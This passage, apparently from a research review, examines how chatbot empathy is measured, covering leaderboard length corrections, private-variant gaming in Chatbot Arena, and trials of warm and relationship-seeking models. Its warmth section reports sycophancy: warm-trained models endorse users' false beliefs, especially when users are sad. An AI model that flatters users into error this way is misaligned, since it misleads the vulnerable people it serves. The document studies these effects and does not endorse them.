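| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Models share a rank when their intervals overlap enough. The two Gemini models wrote long replies and lost places when the company corrected for length. OpenAI's o3 often wrote without headings or lists, and rose from ninth to fifth when the company corrected only for formatting. The votes measure overall preference in general conversation. Headings and bullet points may well win votes on a tax question but lose them on a message about a dying parent, so a leaderboard for empathy would have to estimate its own values of a and b.

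### Is length a confound or part of what people value?

The correction treats length as a nuisance, but extra words can make a reply better. A longer reply to the woman whose father has cancer might repeat its sympathy three times, or it might ask about her brother and suggest how to begin the call. Both kinds of extra length produce the same pattern of votes, so the extended model can't separate them and subtracts the value of both.

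There is still a good case for correcting rankings for length. Language models can easily write longer replies, so a developer who trains for votes will soon get a wordier chatbot, whether or not it has become more empathetic. Without the correction, the extra length raises the chatbot's ranking.

The opposing case is that people read length as a sign of care. Wenger and colleagues asked participants how much effort each reply seemed to have taken. For every extra point of apparent effort on a five-point scale, empathy ratings rose by 0.80 of a point on a seven-point scale, and participants thought the AI's replies had taken more effort than the humans'. If a reply makes someone feel cared for because it seems to have taken effort, even when it came from an AI that made none, then apparent effort is part of perceived empathy, and removing it removes some of what the researchers set out to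 measure.

The term that corrects for loading time could lower a model's score for giving good answers. Users tended to prefer replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they take the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but accepts that something else may explain the pattern. For example, models that reason at length before answering are slower and sometimes better, so users may prefer their replies for their quality.

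An experiment could settle whether length confounds empathy ratings. Researchers could take one reply, lengthen one copy with repetition and another with a relevant question, and ask the people who had described the trouble to rate all three versions. If repetition raised the scores as much as the question did, length would be a confound. Until someone does this, evaluators should publish both the raw and the corrected ratings, as Scale AI does.

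### Distortion of public arenas

Correcting for style can't fix a ranking if the models compete on unequal terms. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena votes covering 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the arena. They disclose this and say they became suspicious when one of those models appeared in few comparisons.

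The main finding of "The Leaderboard Illusion" is that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions in the arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The best of many scores is too high on average, even if every version is equally good, because chance raises some of the scores.

To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators. One finished at 1069 and the other at 1052, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points either way. With margins that size, the best of 27 identical copies would finish about 21 points above their true rating on average. A 21-point lead means winning only about 53% of votes, but it is enough to pass several models when ratings are close together.

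Real versions also differ in style and skill, so the gain from choosing among them will be larger. Two different versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. It is hard to say how much larger the gain is, because Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Some of that gain is real, since voters do like the chosen version better, but the process is unfair because other companies got only one attempt.

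The arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for models from the small company Reka. Developers can usually see the prompts their models receive, so they learn what the arena's visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. A company with plenty of arena data can therefore train its model to suit the arena's visitors without making it better in general.

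The arena's operators replied that a company isn't treated unfairly just because another chooses to submit more models. That would be a good answer if every developer had known about the option, but Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and believe that the operators told only certain companies. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but ask the operators to set a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and publish every score.

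Newer leaderboards have rules against these practices. Scale AI lists only publicly available models, keeps each score up for at least 30 days, gives 30 days' notice before removing a model, and doesn't share the votes behind its rankings with outsiders. Prolific presents the leaderboard described in *HUMAINE* as a direct answer to the arena's problems. It recruited more than 20,000 people in Britain and the United States, chosen to cover 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics. Each was asked to talk to two unnamed models for at least three turns. Participants voted separately on matters such as communication style and trust before choosing an overall winner.

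Prolific sells access to research participants, so it benefits from the view that open voting isn't good enough. Its model adjusts for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics but not for the length or formatting of replies, and a carefully chosen sample of the public can like long replies as much as self-selected voters do.

### Where there is a right answer

Remeli and Hardt (2026) provide the best evidence against all these worries in *Correct Looks Better*. They took five tests with known answers, in subjects such as science and school mathematics, and removed the multiple-choice options so models had to write their answers out. A language model then compared the answers in pairs without seeing the right one, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these comparisons into ratings.

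On four of the five tests, the ranking from comparisons had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy, even though in about 58% of the answer pairs both were right or both were wrong, so the judge could compare them only on other qualities. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own family of models hardly changed the order. On the fifth test, the judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself, and 20% of the pairs of models came out in the wrong order, compared with 38% when the same judge simply marked each answer right or wrong.

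These results are serious evidence against the view that comparisons measure only style, but there are reasons to doubt that they extend to empathy. The judges were language models instructed to choose the answer more likely to be correct, so the results don't directly show how people vote. The systems also ranged from very weak to very strong, and Remeli and Hardt left out models with almost the same accuracy. Polished chatbots that all respond kindly differ much less, so a preference for long replies could easily determine their ranking.

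The researchers' follow-up experiment suggests a deeper problem. Some models don't stop after their final answer and start repeating themselves. When the researchers added this kind of repetition to an answer, the probability that the judge chose it fell from 65% to 29%, but only if both answers were right or both were wrong. When just one was right, repetition made no clear difference, because the judge could go by correctness. Correctness can't decide between two sympathetic replies to a grieving woman, so nothing stops the judge from choosing on other grounds.

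Those other grounds may still be informative. Models that repeat themselves also tend to be less accurate, which is why even the pairs without a right answer gave a fairly good ranking. The same would be true of empathy only if the systems that write longer and tidier replies also understand people better. Researchers could test this by ranking a group of chatbots by the recipients' own ratings, taken as the right answer, and checking how closely strangers' votes reproduce the order. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether their result holds for questions without a known answer.

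## What a high empathy score goes along with

Even a rating that measured only empathy could be of little use. It might rise with a model's general ability, so that a cheaper general test would give the same ranking. Or highly rated replies might not help the people who receive them.

### Empathy scores and general ability

The first version of EQ-Bench, which Paech published in December 2023, has 60 questions. For each one, a model reads a short, tense dialogue and rates from 0 to 10 how strongly a character would feel each of four emotions. In one dialogue, a woman berates an art critic, and the model rates how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive he would feel. The software scales the four ratings to add up to 10, adds up how far each one is from Paech's own answer, and subtracts that total from 10. For example, ratings of 6, 0, 7 and 7 become 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5. Paech's answers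 are 1, 0, 4 and 5, so the distances add up to 4 and the model scores 6. The test measures how well a model understands emotions, but it can't measure perceived empathy because nobody receives a reply.

Paech's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. He concludes that emotional understanding can serve as a proxy for a language model's broad intelligence. But the correlation is based on only 16 models, ranging from an early open model that scored 27% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, to GPT-4, which scored 86%.

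Any two abilities that improve with size and training will correlate strongly in a group that ranges from weak to strong models. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 17, but much less in a class of ten-year-olds. The correlation in Paech's published figures likewise falls to 0.69 among the eight models that scored between 59% and 71% on MMLU. Noise and differences in style are small compared with the gap between the worst and best models, but large compared with the gaps within a narrow group.

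In *HEART*, the Elo ratings for emotional support had a correlation of 0.70 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.29 to 0.89, because there were only 15 models. Two older Llama models at the bottom of both lists raise the correlation a lot. Among the six models with an index of 55 or more, it is only 0.16. Six models are too few to show anything except that the overall correlation is no guide to choosing between strong models.

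The mismatches are more informative than the correlation. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview have the same index, 65, but o3's rating for emotional support is 117 points higher. All four OpenAI models rate 26 to 54 points above a straight line fitted to the 15 models, and all three Gemini models rate 51 to 90 points below it. This suggests that the ratings reflect something about how each company trains its models to talk, which the index doesn't measure. It could be empathy or a house style that judges like.

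Low correlations need the same caution, since noise alone can produce them, as it may have done in AttuneBench. A better test of whether empathy is a distinct quality would be to check whether, among models of equal general ability, the same ones score higher on empathy with new conversations and new raters.

### Feeling empathy and expressing it

*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* tested whether the people who feel the most empathy also express it best. Each of the 968 American adults in the study had three four-minute role plays on the Lend an Ear platform, with GPT-4o playing the person in trouble. A language model scored their messages on the six Lend an Ear questions, which cover three merits and three faults. The total is the merit scores minus the fault scores, and it ranges from −12 to 12.

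Participants had also filled in questionnaires about how much they feel for others. Their answers explained at most 0.4% of the variation in the total scores, a correlation of about 0.06. After the conversations, 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the model judged that only 9% had.

Feeling empathy and expressing it seem to be separate, at least in this setting. Comforting a machine for four minutes may not draw on a person's feelings the way comforting a friend does, and people who describe themselves as empathetic may be wrong about themselves. The researchers limit their findings to conversations between people with little shared history.

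The study also tested whether people can learn to express empathy. It randomly split participants into four groups. Between conversations, one group got no help, one watched two videos of less than a minute each, one got written feedback from an AI coach, and one got both the videos and the feedback.

| Training | Gain in total score (standard deviations) | Participants who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
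| None | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

A gain of almost one standard deviation is large for a study that took about 20 minutes, but only about one in five of the people with an AI coach improved by more than measurement error could explain. The researchers equate one standard deviation with 2.9 points, but scores before any training had a standard deviation of 4.1. Using that figure instead, the coach's gain is about 0.7 standard deviations.

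The coach taught the same six habits that the judge scored, and both were GPT-4o, so the researchers needed to check the scores against people's judgments. A language model compared pairs of conversations 50,000 times, 10,000 for each of the five kinds of trouble, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings with a K of 32. They then picked 150 conversations spread evenly from the lowest-rated tenth to the highest. Another 150 people each saw ten pairs of these conversations and chose the one in each pair that would make someone feel more heard. A Bradley–Terry ranking of their choices had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the Elo ratings.

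That agreement is impressive, but the range of quality matters here too, because the conversations ran from dismissive to skilled. People picked the higher-scoring conversation 93% of the time when the totals differed by ten points, 73% when they differed by five, and 51% when they differed by one, which is no better than guessing. Two polished chatbots might well differ by a point or less. The researchers also say that an observer would prefer a coached person's conversation about two-thirds of the time. But their fitted curve gives 51% for a one-point gap and 65% for five points, so the 2.9 points gained from coaching should win only about 58% of the time.

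High-scoring messages also tended to be more alike. The researchers had four language models play the supporter, and measured how far each message was in meaning from the most similar message by another supporter, where 0 means identical. The models' replies scored high but averaged only 0.18 to 0.20, compared with 0.44 for people chosen at random and 0.35 to 0.38 for the top-scoring tenth of people. Coaching hardly reduced the variety of what people wrote. A judge who reads one conversation at a time can't notice that a chatbot comforts everyone in much the same way.

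### What happens to users

In the Lend an Ear trial, a language model played the person in trouble, so the trial could not test whether empathetic replies help the people who receive them. To find that out, researchers have to measure the recipients afterwards, ideally after randomly assigning them to warmer or colder versions of the same chatbot.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. This one made Llama 3.1 70B either more or less "relationship-seeking", a trait that covers humour, simulated emotion, talking about itself and signs of investment in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions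 of the model, steered at different strengths from cold and formal to very friendly. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had only one conversation.

On scales from 0 to 100, the friendly versions differed from the cold ones as follows:

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
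| Finding the model engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Finding the model likeable | +5.4 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |

Feeling understood, which is very close to perceived empathy, rose more than any other measure. But four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to emotional or social health, with estimates of 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations.

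This is the best evidence that perceived empathy can rise without benefiting users, but it has limits. If the five groups were the same size, about 800 people had a friendly version and 800 a cold one, so the trial could have missed a benefit smaller than roughly 0.14 standard deviations. The participants were a cross-section of adults, many of whom probably had little distress to relieve. A chatbot that jokes and talks about its own life also isn't necessarily responding to the user's feelings, so the trial varied more than empathy.

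The appeal of the friendly versions also faded. They were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but 4 points more in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, though mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "liking" diverging from "wanting", a pattern psychologists also see in some addictions.

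In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that people rated an AI's support as better than a person's only if they had said beforehand that they would rather talk to an AI. The experiments asked people whether they would rather tell a person or an AI about a recent emotional experience, then assigned them one or the other at random for a five-minute text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the analysis covered 944 people. In the studies by Wenger and colleagues, everybody got the source they chose, so the AI's high ratings there may not apply to people who end up with a chatbot because no one else is available.

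Talking to the AI also made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first. In another study, with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations were personal. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people, which gives some reason for concern that AI may replace the support people get from each other rather than add to it. That link is a statistical prediction, and lonely people may be more likely to seek out an AI companion.

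Other trials did find benefits. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared people who had one session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about their breakup with people who only filled in questionnaires. The recruitment target was 220 people, and the main outcome was distress a week later. The session brought a sustained reduction in distress. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several institutions, students assigned to the Flourish app gained in positive feelings compared with a control group, and their loneliness fell faster over the semester. The analysis included students who hardly used the app, which makes the result more convincing.

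These trials are good evidence that a well-designed chatbot can help people, but neither compared a more empathetic version with a less empathetic one. People in the breakup trial may have benefited from the new way of thinking about their relationship, or just from describing what had happened, and a blunter chatbot might have worked as well.

### Whether warmth makes models less accurate

A warm chatbot could also do harm by telling people what they want to hear. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone without changing their content. They trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations, then asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy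 theories and medicine.

The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average.

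Further training can make a model less accurate whatever the new tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold versions were about as accurate as the originals or better. The warm versions wrote shorter replies, but correcting for length only reduced the accuracy gap from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

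*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* is a direct reply, based on a control that Ibrahim and colleagues didn't use. The researchers trained three small models on similar ChatGPT conversations, once with the replies made warmer and once with the original replies. Averaging their results over the three models gives:

| Correct answers | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warmer replies |
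|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 56.3% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 64.3% | 59.3% | 59.0% |

Training on casual conversations lowered the models' scores on factual tests by 5 to 7 points, whether or not the replies were warm. The researchers attribute the drop to the mismatch between the conversations and the tests. When they trained on a smaller dataset that resembled the tests, most of the drop disappeared, even with warm replies.

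Both results could be right. The models in the reply have about 8 billion parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that their smallest model lost some general knowledge in training while the larger ones didn't. The reply also used ten times as many conversations, which could do more damage. Cold training is a weaker control in one way, because a concise, direct style might improve accuracy, which would make warmth look more harmful than it is. The obvious next experiment is to train a large model on the original replies.

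The reply's own figures also suggest that warmth is partly to blame. One of its tests, MASK, checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. After training on the smaller dataset, all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower for honesty if every response was warm. They did better if the tone varied by subject, with warmth for emotional support and directness for mathematics. Agreeing with the user was the hardest habit to break. In the best result from these training experiments, a model resisted the user's opinion in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%.

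However, warmth may be separable from giving in to the user. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained four models to be warm but not agreeable. The models became warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge. One proposed explanation for the link between warmth and compliance is that the two lie in similar directions in a model's internal activations, so ordinary training for one also increases the other.

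There is fairly good evidence that training a model to be warm with everyone, on every subject, makes it more likely to endorse a mistake, especially when the user is sad. The evidence for the broader claim that warmth makes models less knowledgeable is weaker. The five models Ibrahim and colleagues studied all date from 2024, and companies now use more elaborate training, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is unknown.

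### Preference and benefit

Preference may still be the right thing to measure, since users can judge better than researchers what a conversation was worth. Someone may want to feel understood for an evening without expecting a better score on a health questionnaire a month later, and few people judge their friends by that standard. In therapy, clients who rate their therapist as more empathetic do tend to have better results. Shi and colleagues also found that AI support seemed better only to people who had asked for it, which supports taking people's wishes seriously.

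Iyer and colleagues accept the opposing view that what people prefer can differ from what benefits them, and that developers who pursue preference may lose the benefit. The results of Kirk and colleagues support this, but they also raise a problem for anyone who cares only about preference. In votes collected on the first day, the friendly chatbot's lead on engagement would be almost three times as large as it was four weeks later, and developers can't tell from the votes which day should count. If talking to an AI makes people prefer AI, as Shi and colleagues found, later votes for it are also partly due to that exposure.

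Preference is least reliable when the user is mistaken. Suppose the woman whose father has cancer writes that she is heartbroken and that she thinks a herbal remedy will cure him. A reply that shares her sorrow and agrees about the remedy could get top scores from her and from most strangers who read it. Neither EPITOME nor Lend an Ear includes a question about whether a reply is true. Developers can easily test for this by adding false beliefs to some test messages and scoring the replies for accuracy as well as empathy.

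Testing for benefit is harder. None of these trials randomly assigned distressed people to chatbot versions that differed only in empathy score and then measured their distress weeks later. The difference between two decent chatbots is likely to be small. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people per version, which is more than most academic teams can recruit but very few for a company with millions of users.
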